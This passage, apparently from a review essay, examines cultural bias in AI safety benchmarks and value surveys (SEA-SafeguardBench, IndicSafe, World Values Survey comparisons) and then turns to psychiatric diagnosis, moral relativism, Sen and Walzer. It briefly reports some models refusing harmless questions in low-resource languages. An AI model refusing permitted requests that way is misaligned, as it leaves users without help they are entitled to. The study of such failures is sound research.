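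*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) separates language from culture more cleanly. It covers seven Southeast Asian countries and has 21,640 samples, each in both English and a local language such as Thai, Burmese or Tagalog. It tests how well safety filters and general models sort text into safe and harmful, using a score out of 100 that rewards catching harmful text without flagging harmless text.

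The benchmark has three sets of material. The first consists of general safety prompts translated from existing English benchmarks. The second consists of clearly safe and clearly harmful prompts that native speakers wrote about local topics such as festivals and landmarks. The third covers things people should not do in a particular country, so filtering them correctly requires knowledge of the local norm. Four annotators from the region voted on whether each of these items was safe.

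Culture seems to affect the filters' scores about six times as much as language does. Switching from English to a local language lowered scores by only five or six points in each set of prompts. Local names also had little effect, and the filters generally did well on clear-cut prompts about local topics. But on prompts that required knowledge of a norm, the average score was about 36 points lower than on the general prompts, in both English and local languages.

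The scoring method probably inflates that ratio. On this scale, a filter's score falls when harmful items become rarer, even if the filter is no worse. Annotators found many of the culturally difficult prompts neither safe nor harmful, and the researchers counted these as safe, which made harmful prompts rarer in that set. For responses, where they counted such items as harmful, the score dropped by about 21 points, still more than three times the effect of language.

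Reminding a model to consider a country's norms does not always help. On the difficult prompts in local languages, a reminder raised the score of Gemma-SEA-LION, a model trained on a large amount of Southeast Asian text, by 7.3 points but lowered the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o by 1.5. Some models apparently lack knowledge of those norms, so reminders alone would not close the gap for them.

Other studies show that the safety of some systems' responses depends heavily on language. For *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) had native speakers translate 500 prompts on subjects such as caste, religion and health into 12 South Asian languages, which kept the cultural content the same while the language changed. Ten models' responses got the same safety label in all the languages for only 12.8% of prompts. Responses to the question whether Brahmins are superior to other castes, for example,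 were labeled "unsafe" in English and Hindi but "safe" or "ambiguous" in Odia, Telugu and Punjabi. Some models also refused harmless questions in languages with little training data.

The 12.8% figure makes the responses look less consistent than they were, because all twelve labels have to match. If each translation independently received the usual label 84% of the time, all twelve would match for only about 12% of prompts. Some of the variation also comes from the judge, GPT-4o, whose agreement with human raters was 0.64, where 1 is perfect. Even so, the responses varied too much for a test in one language to be a reliable guide to the others.

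Singapore is a clearer case because its residents use several languages but live under the same laws. In a study that Mustafa and Wu cite, the safety filter WildGuard scored 78.89 out of 100 on Singlish, the local form of English mixed with other languages, but 2.32 on Tamil. A commercial filter from Amazon fell from 66.50 on Singlish to 0.06 on Chinese. Differences in national norms can hardly explain drops this large. A shortage of text is also an unlikely explanation, at least for Chinese, so the makers may not have designed the filters for these languages.

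The amount of text available in a language does not reliably predict how well systems perform in it. In a series of hate-speech competitions in India, the best system for Bodo, which has very little online text, scored 0.85 out of 1, while the best for English scored 0.81. Annotators had agreed with one another much more often on the Bodo items, which were also easier. A low score in one language may therefore mean that its test is harder or its answer key less consistent.

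These studies suggest that language ability is the main problem for many filters and weaker models, while leading models more often fail to recognise or apply local norms. This doesn't show that the models apply Western norms instead. A model that lets a user in Delhi offend a neighbour may not be applying any norm, and these models also missed more than half of the French sensitivities. A simpler explanation is that their training data covers American life much more than life anywhere else.

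### Disagreement over the correct mark

All these tests compare the output of a model or filter with a correct label, which usually comes from human raters. For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate how offensive English social media comments were. At least three people from each of eight world regions rated every comment. The ratings differed substantially between regions, and people in China, Brazil and Egypt gave significantly different ratings from the others. Participants also answered a questionnaire about moral values such as loyalty, equality and respect for authority, and these values helped explain their ratings.

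Poor English is an unlikely reason for the differences. All the participants said that they read and wrote English well, and they could mark any comment they did not understand. People in North America, Western Europe and Oceania marked about 6% of comments, compared with 2% to 4% in other regions, although some participants elsewhere may have been reluctant to admit confusion.

People disagreed more often in the study than they would about ordinary text, because Davani and colleagues chose half of the comments from those likely to divide opinion. That suits a study of disagreement, but the results are weak evidence about clear-cut prompts, such as a request for help with fraud.

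*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) compared hate speech labels from five countries where English is an official or main language. More than 1,000 people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States labelled 1,580 posts as hate speech or not. Each post got five labels from each country, and the majority label counted as that country's. All five countries agreed on only 56.2% of the posts. Among pairs of countries, Australia and Britain agreed most often, on 83.7%, and Singapore and South Africa least often, on 74.0%. AI models tended to match the labels from Australia, Britain and the United States better than those from Singapore and South Africa.

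Differences between individual raters explain most of this disagreement. For each post, the researchers also formed groups of five raters at random from all the countries and compared the groups' majority verdicts. Two countries agreed 78.8% of the time on average, and given the number of posts, the mixed groups can have agreed only about three percentage points more often. But there were also consistent national differences. In eight of the ten pairs of countries, one country used the label "hate" significantly more often than the other.

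Some national differences are about knowledge rather than values. The posts included a racist joke about Harlem, a historically Black neighbourhood of New York. Raters in four of the countries called it hate speech, but most South African raters did not. They may not have understood the reference, which seems likelier than South Africans being more tolerant of racism against Black people. If so, the American label is the better one for South Africa too.

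Other disagreements would remain even if everyone understood the text. In Thailand, insulting the royal family is a crime, and many Thais consider criticising it inappropriate, although that is legal. Some of the annotators for *SEA-SafeguardBench* marked such criticism as safe and others as unsafe, so the researchers added the label "sensitive" for items without a clear majority. Existing filters can only classify text as safe or harmful, so to calculate a score, Tasawong and colleagues counted sensitive requests as safe and sensitive responses as harmful. Thais who see nothing wrong with criticising the king could object to counting the responses as harmful, while those who find it unacceptable could object to counting the requests as safe.

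## Value evaluations, where the Western answer is counted as the bias

Value evaluations partly reverse the practice Kleinman criticised. Many use survey answers from around the world as the standard and count a model's closeness to Western answers as a fault. Models tested in 2025 and 2026 still lean towards the answers of rich, liberal countries, though their exact positions change with the wording of the questions. This does not establish what a model should tell a user in Lagos or Lima, because the claim that it should match the local majority needs a separate argument.

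Researchers often call this bias "WEIRD", short for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. The label marks Western people as the special case, much as DSM-IV's glossary marked Malays and Haitians. The reversal is only partial, though, because Western social scientists designed many of the questionnaires. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that one popular theory of moral values, used in some AI tests, came from studies of WEIRD people. The questions may therefore reflect Western ideas about which values matter, even when the answers come from around the world.

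### From a survey question to a distance

Suppose a survey asks whether men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. The tester asks a model the same question 100 times, since its answers can vary, and compares the distribution of its answers with that of people's answers in each country. The figures here are invented.

| | Agree | Neither | Disagree | Distance from the model |
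|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 10% | 10% | 80% | – |
| Country A | 15% | 15% | 70% | 10 points |
| Country B | 60% | 20% | 20% | 60 points |

A simple measure of distance is half the sum of the differences, or d = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|, where pᵢ is the model's share for answer i and qᵢ is the country's. For country B, the differences of 50, 10 and 60 points add up to 120, so the distance is 60. This means 60 of every 100 people in country B would have to change their answer to match the model. The tester averages the distances across all questions, and the model most resembles the country with the lowest average.

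Some researchers compare average answers instead, which is simpler but can hide disagreement. If half of a country's people answer 1 on a ten-point scale and the other half answer 10, their average is 5.5. A model that answers 5 half the time and 6 the other half has the same average, but the distance between the two distributions would be 100 points, the maximum, because nobody in the country answered 5 or 6.

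GlobalOpinionQA, a 2023 dataset, helped to establish this kind of comparison. It combines questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their morals and beliefs, with questions from the Pew Global Attitudes surveys (*Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models*, 2026). The study that introduced it found that models' answers still differed from people's even when the prompt told a model to answer for a particular country (Nguyen and Ahmad, *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, 2026).

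### A model compared with 65 nations

In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) objected to the habit of calling AI models "human-like" without saying which humans they resemble. They used World Values Survey answers from 94,278 people in 65 nations, collected between 2017 and 2022. They asked an OpenAI model, which *Measuring the Machine* (2026) identifies as GPT-3.5, the survey's questions and sampled 1,000 answers to each, roughly as many as a national survey would collect. After cleaning the data, they had 262 survey measures.

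The model's answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Britain, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands. They were farthest from those of countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

In their main analysis, Atari and colleagues scored each nation's similarity to the model by correlating the nation's average answers with the model's answers. They then compared these scores with other researchers' published measure of cultural distance from the United States, which was available for 49 of the nations. The greater the distance, the lower the similarity tended to be, with a correlation of −0.70, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

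Because this measure is centered on the United States, it cannot show whether the model resembled Americans in particular or people in rich countries generally. Similarity correlated even more strongly with development, at 0.85 for both income per person and the United Nations' Human Development Index. Uruguay's place beside the United States also suggests that "Western" only roughly describes what the model resembled.

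The model's answers were not especially close to those of any population, either. Atari and colleagues also used statistics to reduce the answers to fewer dimensions, and the model was an outlier among the human populations on two of them. A model can therefore answer more like Americans than like Pakistanis and still not answer like any nation.

The lean appeared in how the model grouped things as well as in its opinions. In one task, it had to pick which two of three things go together, such as shampoo, hair and beard. People in WEIRD countries more often pair hair with beard, because both belong to the same category, while people elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo, because shampoo is used on hair. The model's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

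### Whether the lean persists

A widely cited 2024 study used only ten questions from the same family of surveys to place five OpenAI models on a map of the world's values. One axis runs from "survival", an emphasis on economic and physical security, to "self-expression", an emphasis on personal freedom, and the other runs from traditional to secular. All five models landed near the English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that naming a country in the prompt brought the later models closer to that country's actual position for 71–81% of countries, but this did not remove the Western lean.

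Nguyen and Ahmad repeated this test on 12 models from American, European and Chinese developers, including one made for Arabic speakers. Two models refused too many of the questions to be placed on the map. The other ten, including four from China, all landed in the self-expression half. They varied widely on the traditional-secular axis, with four in the traditional half. The ten therefore all leaned towards personal freedom, but not all towards secular values. Most of the models were small or old, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the newer ones, leaned the same way.

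The Economist tested 25 leading models in July 2026. Most of them fell in the same quarter of the map as the Western democracies, according to Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026), a blog post that quotes the Economist article at length. Their answers were generally more secular than those countries' and placed more weight on personal freedom. The exception was xAI's Grok, whose answers placed a high value on personal freedom but were more traditional than those of nearly every country.

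Training a model in China does not seem to remove the lean toward Western values. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models with thousands of people from both countries and concluded, in the words of its subtitle, that "U.S. Values Persist in Chinese LLMs".

The cause is less certain. Atari and colleagues blamed the training text, most of which comes from WEIRD people. Nguyen and Ahmad doubt that this is the whole explanation, because models trained heavily on Chinese still scored in the self-expression half. But they asked every question in English, which may have limited the effect of the Chinese text. The Economist's article describes a model called Talkie, trained only on text from before 1931, which answered that God was extremely important and that it was proud to be a British citizen. Training text can clearly change the answers, at least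 when developers restrict it that severely.

Survey answers may also be a poor guide to the advice a model gives. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas for users from ten countries. Two other AI models scored the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting family and community first) to 5 (strongly individualist). On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey figures for the user's country. The gap was largest for Nigeria, and Japan was the only country for which the advice was more collectivist than the survey figures.

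These gaps are hard to trust because the survey figures and the advice scores do not share a real scale. On four of the ten dilemmas, the study puts Japan at exactly 5, the individualist end of the scale, so the models could only match Japan or score as more collectivist. On the same four, it puts Nigeria at about 1, so the models were almost bound to score as more individualist.

Comparing the advice scores with one another is safer. The average score was 4.23 for Americans but 3.05 for users who wrote in English and said they were from India. The judging models knew each user's country, which may have influenced their scores, but the three advising models do not seem to give everyone the same Western advice.

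### When nobody names a country

Many users never mention where they live, so a model's default answer matters more than its answer to a prompt that names India. Chang, Qu and Li (2026) tested such a default in *Metaphors We Compute By*. They asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash to complete sentences such as "Death is like ..." with a metaphor grounded in the culture of the United States, Japan, China, India or Brazil, or with no culture named. They collected 20 metaphors for each of five concepts under each of these six conditions, 600 in all. Another Google model turned each metaphor into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so they could measure how far apart the groups were.

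For each concept, they tested whether the default metaphors were closer to the American ones than to those of each other country. The default was significantly closer to the United States in six of the 20 comparisons. Five of those six concerned time or death. The default was closer to the other country in two comparisons, and the remaining 12 showed no significant difference. It was never significantly closer to the United States than to Japan, and for the concept of success it was closer to Japan.

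Even the six results in favour of an American default have another possible explanation. When the prompt named India, 17 of the 20 metaphors about death described a clay pot that breaks and releases its air into the sky, an image from Hindu philosophy. For China, most described a fallen leaf returning to its roots. A group of near-identical metaphors about clay pots will be far from almost anything else. The default may therefore have been closer to the American metaphors only because the Indian and Chinese ones were so peculiar.

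Opinion surveys do not point to a single country either. *The world's leading AI models may be more Canadian than American* (McIntyre, 2026) reports a study by Transformer Lab, a Toronto company, which found that leading models tend to be closer to Canadian than to American public opinion on a range of social and political questions. McIntyre also reports that The Economist compared models with American voters and found all of them much closer to Biden's voters than to Trump's. "American values" is thus a misleading name for the default, since about half of American voters would not recognise it as theirs.

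### Answers that change with the format

A model may answer a question differently when the tester changes its format but not its meaning. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) showed this in *Randomness, Not Representation* with five leading models of the time, using 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and people's answers from 15 countries. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the number of an option instead of its text. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries (a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1).

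Khan and colleagues also re-examined a claim that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. When the model had to choose between lives in two countries, it ranked some countries above others. When it could also answer "no preference", it did so for every pair. The forced choices are therefore weak evidence for a settled belief that some lives are worth more, though they could still show what a model might do when it cannot stay neutral.

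Telling a model to answer as a person from a given country also worked badly. With a simple instruction, the models' answers were about six times as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from one another. An automatically improved prompt reduced this to about twice as far. Brazilians' answers would therefore have been a better guide to what Indonesians think than the answers of a model told to play an Indonesian.

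People's answers also depend on a survey's format. Khan and colleagues compared the shifts in the models' answers with the differences between countries, not with the shifts that the same changes would cause in people, so their results do not show how much less stable the models are than people. They also say that such evaluations are not "fundamentally invalid".

Nguyen and Ahmad's study offers a partial reply to the objection, because they measured the instability and still found the lean. For each model and question, they calculated a ratio of noise to signal:

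(σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

The first term measures how much the answers vary when the tester repeats the same prompt, the second how much they vary across 30 wordings of the instructions, and the third how much the models differ from one another. A ratio above 1 means that the noise is larger than the differences between models. The ratio was above 1 for 49 (42%) of the 117 assessable combinations of model and question. When asked whether homosexuality can be justified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 departed from its usual answer in 25 of 29 rewordings. A change of tone moved Mistral-7B, a small model, by 2.4 units on the map, about as far as some countries are from each other.

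Yet the average position of the ten models was within 0.4 units of the 2024 result. Rewording the instructions did not remove the models' lean towards self-expression and secular values. On average, friendly and combative instructions moved the models further towards those values than neutral ones did.

The 42% figure also overstates the problem for anyone who wants to compare models with countries, because the ratio uses the differences between models as its signal. If every model's average answer to the question on homosexuality were between 8.5 and 9.5 out of 10, and rewording moved each by a point, the ratio would be well above 1. Nobody could tell the models apart, but a country with an average of 2 would still be far from all of them. The method can support the claim that models lean towards self-expression, but it is not precise enough to show that a particular model is more Canadian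 than American.

Refusals are harder to deal with than noise. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B refused to say whether homosexuality or abortion can be justified, however the question was worded. Nguyen and Ahmad observe that such topics separate cultures most clearly and are also the ones developers are most likely to treat as sensitive in safety training. Models that decline to give an opinion are harder to place on the map, which is a drawback for researchers but not obviously for users.

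### Resemblance and obligation

The statement that a model resembles the Dutch more than the Ethiopians is a description. A critic who calls this resemblance a fault must also assume that a model ought to answer as most people around the user would. Surveys cannot show that this assumption is right, because they measure what people think, not whether a machine should agree with them. The assumption would follow from moral relativism, the view that right and wrong depend on a society's own norms, but many critics of Western bias would not accept that view.

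The local distribution of answers is the right standard for some tasks. If a charity in Cairo wants to know how Egyptians would answer a question, a model that answers as Dutch people would has made a factual error. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) tested four recent models on 101 questions from the World Values Survey and measured whether naming a country moved their answers towards that country's distribution.

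In one of Jeripity Venkata's dilemmas, a woman who married six months ago writes that her husband and both families expect her to leave her job, but she does not want to. The models tended to tell her that her career matters. Of the ten topics, this one produced the largest gap between the models' advice and the survey figures, which Jeripity Venkata calls "ground truth". By that standard, the models would have done better to encourage many of these women to give up their jobs. Jeripity Venkata does not recommend this and writes that the right response depends on what users want, so "ground truth" is a misleading name for the survey figures.

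Matching a whole distribution makes even less sense as a rule for advice. If 60% of people in a woman's country thought she should stay at home, a model that matched them would tell 60% of such women to resign and 40% to keep working, effectively at random.

There is still a good argument for giving local opinion some weight. A few companies, most of them American, shape the advice that hundreds of millions of people receive, and people in Nigeria have a better claim to decide Nigerian customs than a developer in San Francisco. A national survey at least records their views. The argument is convincing for questions such as how to address an elder or what to bring to a funeral, but weaker when the local norm restricts the person asking for help.

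*Should LLMs Be WEIRD?*, by Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, scores five models separately on their closeness to WEIRD countries and on whether their answers conflict with human-rights principles. The two scores can move in opposite directions. If a model came to agree with most people in the invented country B that men have more right to scarce jobs, its answers would be less WEIRD but also less consistent with equal treatment. Western answers can still be wrong, even when they are popular in a country such as the Netherlands.

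### Whether a national average is a fair default

Even if local opinion should guide a model, someone has to decide whose opinion counts as local. In country B, 60% of people agreed that men have more right to scarce jobs and 20% disagreed. If country B has 100 million adults, a model that adopted the majority view would give 20 million of them a default they reject. Many of them are probably women who want a job.

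AlKhamissi and colleagues criticise six of the benchmarks they reviewed for treating a majority's judgement as the correct answer. They argue that disagreement is a normal part of any culture and should not be averaged away as error. In The Economist's comparison, for example, a model at the American average would fall between Biden's voters and Trump's, and might satisfy neither.

A national default can also turn into a stereotype. When Chang and colleagues asked for Indian metaphors about death, the metaphors varied much less than when they named no country. India has some 200 million Muslims, and a Muslim in Lucknow who mentioned living in India when asking for help with a eulogy might well receive the clay pot metaphor from Hindu philosophy.

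A world average would not be neutral either. If every person counts equally, India has about 400 times the influence of Uruguay, and if every country counts equally, each Uruguayan has about 400 times the influence of each Indian.

A national average is still a reasonable guess when the user has mentioned only a country, nearly everyone there agrees, and a mistake would be easy to correct, as with taking off one's shoes at the door in Japan. It is a poor guess on questions that divide the country. The Hong Kong patients with anorexia illustrate the risk, since most of them did not fear fatness but 29 of the 70 did. If doctors there had replaced the Western requirement of that fear with a requirement that patients not have it, they would have missed those 29.

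## How diagnoses differ from moral judgements

Kleinman's criticism may not carry over to lists of harms, because doctors can check a diagnosis against what happens to patients, while the judgement that torture is wrong cannot be checked in quite that way. This difference could be used to argue that the charge of parochialism is weaker for AI evaluations than for the DSM, or that it is stronger. Both arguments have some force, and which deserves more weight depends on the norm in question and on an unsettled philosophical dispute about the nature of morality.

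### What could show that a diagnosis is wrong

A diagnosis of anorexia nervosa implies claims about the illness's cause, its likely course and the treatments that should help. If patients with the same diagnosis in two countries died at very different rates, or recovered on different treatments, psychiatrists would have reason to doubt that they had the same illness. In the Hong Kong follow-up study, patients died and recovered about as often as Western ones, which supported the diagnosis regardless of what people there thought of it.

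A rater who marks a response "harmful" claims that the model should not have given it. Like a diagnosis, this claim can depend on facts. Advice on selling fake malaria pills is harmful partly because people who take the pills may die, as a doctor in Lagos could confirm. But people can agree on all the consequences of mocking a god or defying a father and still disagree about whether anyone did wrong.

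### Values inside the idea of a disorder

Diagnoses also depend partly on social standards. Jerome Wakefield, an American scholar of mental health, defines a disorder as a "harmful dysfunction". Some mechanism in the body or mind must fail to do what natural selection shaped it to do, and the failure must harm the person by the standards of their society. By this definition, a brain fault that stops someone learning to read is a disorder in Sweden, but not in a society without writing, where it does no harm. A Swede who cannot read only because nobody taught him has no disorder either, because no mechanism has failed.

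The philosopher Christopher Boorse (2024) defends a rival theory that leaves out harm. In his theory, disease depends on how well the parts of an organism work compared with what is normal for the species. The brain fault would then be a disease in both societies, and values would matter only when people decided whether to treat it. If Boorse is right, diagnoses remain fairly distinct from moral judgements. They are less distinct if Wakefield is right, because every diagnosis is then partly a judgement about harm, though psychiatrists can still be wrong about whether there is a dysfunction.

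Some diagnoses refer explicitly to local norms. Prolonged grief disorder, in the current edition of the DSM, requires grief that is severe and disabling at least a year after a death and that clearly exceeds the norms of the patient's culture. *On the concept, taxonomy, and transculturality of disordered grief* (Gouveia, 2024) describes a Navajo custom that restricts open grief to four days, and Mediterranean societies where widows mourned for many years. A widow who still wept every day after eighteen months might therefore meet the cultural criterion in one community but not in another.

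Gouveia accepts that people everywhere seem disposed to feel sad after a loss, but argues that no biological threshold independent of culture separates normal grief from disordered grief. Nobody yet knows the biological mechanism of many other conditions, and Thornton calls the belief that these have a universal core "an article of faith". Psychiatrists can still follow their patients and see who recovers, but that is a much weaker check than the blood test that showed the oximeters were faulty.

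### The removal of homosexuality from the manual

The first edition of the DSM, in 1952, listed homosexuality as a disorder. In December 1973 the trustees of the American Psychiatric Association voted to remove it. Drescher (2015), in *Out of DSM*, writes that psychiatrists had based their view of homosexuality largely on patients who sought treatment. In the late 1950s the psychologist Evelyn Hooker compared the psychological test results of 30 gay and 30 heterosexual men, none of them psychiatric patients, and found no more signs of disturbance among the gay men. Most American psychiatrists ignored this research until gay activists disrupted the association's annual meetings in 1970 and 1971. Drescher considers the activism the most significant catalyst for the change.

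Hooker's result alone could not settle whether homosexuality was a disorder, because a psychiatrist who regarded it as an illness in itself could reply that the 30 men were ill but otherwise well adjusted. The American Psychiatric Association needed a rule about what counts as a disorder, and the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer proposed one in its *Homosexuality and Sexual Orientation Disturbance* (1973). Under his rule, a disorder had to regularly cause distress or come with a general impairment in social functioning. Spitzer argued that if falling short of society's ideal were enough, the diagnostic manual would also have to list celibacy, vegetarianism and racism.

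This rule itself contains a value judgement, because it counts a person's suffering but not the neighbours' disapproval. Spitzer still tried to separate diagnosis from morality, and wrote that the change did not mean homosexuality was "normal" or as valuable as heterosexuality. The association took a moral position in a separate document that month. Its *Position Statement on Homosexuality and Civil Rights* (1973) deplored discrimination in employment and housing, on the ground that homosexuality implied no impairment of judgement or reliability.

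Psychoanalysts who opposed the removal petitioned for a referendum, in which 58% of about 10,000 voters upheld the removal. Opponents have complained ever since that science cannot be decided by a vote. Drescher replies that the members were voting on whether to support the trustees' decision and, by extension, the scientific process behind it. He adds that astronomers also voted on whether Pluto was a planet. A vote can decide which diagnoses a manual lists, but not whether someone is ill. Similarly, researchers cannot settle a moral question with a survey, because the responses do not determine what is right.

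The new rule was also imperfect. The trustees had replaced the old diagnosis with one for people distressed by their homosexuality, even though the distress might come from other people's hostility. Critics asked whether short people who were unhappy about their height were mentally ill too. The manual's editors dropped the last version of this diagnosis in 1987.

### Two arguments from the same difference

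The argument that the charge is weaker for AI runs as follows.

1. Some moral norms bind people who reject them.
2. Where people first wrote such a norm down makes no difference to whether it binds.
3. So a critic who shows that the norm is Euro-American in origin leaves its authority intact.

Anorexia patients in Hong Kong who did not fear fatness were evidence that this fear was wrong as a diagnostic criterion. A moral rule, unlike a diagnosis, has authority even over people who reject it, so a torturer who sees nothing wrong with torture is not evidence against the ban.

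A relativist will reject premise 1, but even someone who accepts it has to say which norms it covers, since it surely doesn't cover the American drinking age. Premise 2 is about whether a norm is valid, not whether the people who wrote it have good reason to think so. People who consult only their own community can easily mistake a local habit for a universal rule. Premise 2 also applies to norms from anywhere. If a duty to ageing parents set out in a Chinese text binds everyone, it binds Californians too, but a list of harms compiled only from American sources may leave it out.

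The argument that the charge is stronger starts from the lack of an outside check.

1. People can correct a parochial list only if something besides their own opinions reveals its errors.
2. For diagnoses, biology and the course of an illness can do this.
3. For moral norms, nothing can.
4. So errors in a parochial list of harms will probably last longer than errors in the DSM, and the charge is more serious for AI.

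Premise 2 fits dementia better than grief. Premise 3 is too strong, because biology is not the only check. People can discover that a moral rule conflicts with another rule they hold, rests on a false belief, or hurts people they have never listened to. All three happened before the 1973 decision. Spitzer's comparison with celibacy exposed an inconsistency, Hooker's tests contradicted a belief about gay men, and activists told psychiatrists what the diagnosis had done to them. These checks are less decisive than a death rate, since a determined opponent can usually reject one of their assumptions.

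Premise 3 also creates a problem for the critics who rely on it. If nothing could ever show that a list of harms was wrong, a parochial list would only express preferences, and critics could not call it mistaken. They could still object to a few companies using their power to impose their preferences on everyone else.

A person can accept much of both arguments, because one is about what makes a norm valid and the other is about how people find out whether it is valid. A norm might bind everyone even if the people who wrote it cannot reliably tell it from their own customs. The charge of cultural bias would then give them a reason to doubt their list without showing that any particular norm on it was wrong.

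### The anthropologists and universal rights

Anthropologists raised a similar charge in 1947, 50 years before Kleinman's article on DSM-IV, while the United Nations was preparing the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The American Anthropological Association's *Statement on Human Rights* asked how the declaration could apply to all human beings and not merely express the values of Western Europe and America. It argued that people develop their personalities through their culture, so respect for individuals requires respect for cultures. It also argued that nobody has found a scientific way to rank cultures, and that values are relative to the culture they come from, so a declaration that grows out of one culture's moral code will apply less well to mankind as a whole.

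The lack of a method for ranking cultures does not support the conclusion that people should respect them, because it is equally compatible with indifference. The statement also presented respect for cultures as a duty for everyone, including the colonial powers, whose own traditions had taught them otherwise. If all values are relative to a culture, it is hard to see why a culture of conquerors should have that duty. Thornton found the same difficulty in the claim that every diagnosis is true only for some culture.

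The association did not apply its relativism consistently. It called for "world-wide standards of freedom and justice", although it wanted them to rest on each society's own idea of freedom. It also suggested that when governments shut their citizens out of power or try to conquer weaker peoples, their citizens might appeal to their culture's deeper values against their rulers, because a political system is "only a small part of their total culture". This is a useful warning against mistaking a country's laws for its morality, but it doesn't help the victims if the deeper values also favour conquest.

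By the end of the century the association had largely reversed its position. Its *Declaration on Anthropology and Human Rights* (1999) took the Universal Declaration and the treaties against torture and genocide as a starting point. The association also accepted a duty to protest when any culture or society denies people the chance to realise their humanity.

The American Anthropological Association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* went further, saying that laws acknowledge human rights but do not create them. It added that earlier attempts to write these rights down had been "culture-bound", the label DSM-IV's editors had put on koro. The two claims are compatible, because a right may belong to everyone even if the people who first described it gave a parochial description, much as doctors in London and Paris described a real illness that later psychiatrists defined too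 narrowly. The statement is less helpful on how to improve a description. It asks all interested parties to agree on the laws that recognise rights, and in many countries those parties include the government that violates those rights.

### Why disagreement does not establish relativism

The 1947 statement observed that societies have different values and concluded that values are relative. Universalists, unlike relativists, hold that at least some acts are right or wrong whatever a society's norms are. Both sides can accept every anthropological report of disagreement between societies, because they differ over what that disagreement means.

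In the 1974 referendum, a large minority of psychiatrists voted against the removal of homosexuality from the manual. Nobody concludes that homosexuality was a disorder for them and not for the majority. Some of the minority were mistaken about the facts, and others had a different idea of what a disorder is. Moral disagreements often have similar sources. Two villages might agree that people should not endanger their neighbours, yet only one punishes women as witches, mainly because people there believe that witches cause disease.

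The same principle can also require different acts in different circumstances. A family in a desert may think it shameful to pour away water, while a family beside a lake does not think about it. Universalists can easily accept this, since both families may believe that people should not waste what others need.

Some moral disputes persist among careful people who know the same facts. Relativists say the best explanation is that no single answer is correct, which is a better argument than pointing to disagreement alone. Universalists reply that moral questions may simply be hard, and that people often have an interest in the wrong answer, as slave-owners did. Neither explanation is obviously better in every case. Persistent disagreement is a reason for benchmark makers to be less confident, even if it doesn't show that both sides are right.

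Relativism also implies that if a society's norms determine what is right, the first person there to condemn slavery was wrong until those norms changed. A relativist can answer that the reformer appealed to the society's deeper values, as the anthropologists suggested in 1947, but then has to say which of its conflicting values are deeper. Agreement between societies is also weak evidence that a norm is right. Many societies once accepted slavery, and the study of 60 societies that approved of courage and returning favours shows that those norms are widespread, but not that anyone ought to follow them.

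### Sen on "Asian values"

In the 1990s some Asian governments argued that Asian cultures put order and discipline before individual freedom, and that political and civil rights therefore mattered less there. The Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen gave the best-known reply in *Human Rights and Asian Values* (1997). He pointed out that Asia had about 60% of the world's people, and that they shared no set of values that distinguished them from everyone else. Confucius, whom defenders of authoritarian rule liked to cite, advised a follower to tell a prince the truth even if it gave offence.

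Sen also divided the modern idea of liberty into parts, including the ideas that freedom matters for those who count in a society and that everybody counts. Aristotle defended the first but excluded women and slaves from it. The Indian emperor Ashoka, in the third century BC, called for tolerance towards everyone, including forest tribes. Before the Enlightenment, Europe and Asia each had some parts of the modern idea, but neither had all of it. It is therefore misleading to call freedom Western simply because its current form developed in the West.

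This history weakens the claim that freedom is foreign to Asia, but an emperor's inscriptions are poor evidence of what most subjects believed. Sen's case for rights does not depend on them. Sen argues that people have a right not to be tortured because they are human, whatever their government wants, and that Western support for freedom cannot weaken an Asian's claim to that right. This is close to the argument that a norm's origin does not affect its authority. It will not persuade somebody who doubts that any rights come with being human, but it shows that a critic of a Western norm needs a reason other than its origin to reject it.

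### Walzer and the marchers in Prague

In *Thick and Thin*, the political philosopher Michael Walzer (1994) tries to explain how people with different moralities can still share some moral ideas. He recalls television pictures from Prague in 1989, where marchers carried signs that said "Truth" and "Justice". Viewers abroad understood at once that the marchers wanted leaders who didn't lie and police who didn't arrest people arbitrarily. Walzer calls this shared understanding a thin morality. If the same citizens later designed a health service, they would draw on their own history and ideas of fairness, a thick morality that they would not expect foreigners to adopt.

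Psychiatrists treat an illness as a core with local forms, but Walzer argues against treating thin and thick moralities this way. In his view, people grow up with a thick morality rather than starting with a few universal principles and elaborating them. The thin morality consists of features that keep recurring in different thick ones, such as rules against murder, deceit, torture and tyranny.

For this reason Walzer doubts that anyone could write down the moral minimum in neutral language. Esperanto was invented as a language for the whole world, but it is closer to European languages than to any others, and a list of universal rules will likewise take on the idiom of whoever writes it. Late twentieth-century Americans and Europeans would probably write it in terms of rights. Walzer does not think this is a fault, as long as other people can translate the list into their own terms. If he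 is right, the American idiom of a hazard taxonomy is no objection by itself, and what matters is whether people in Jakarta would recognise the harms it lists.

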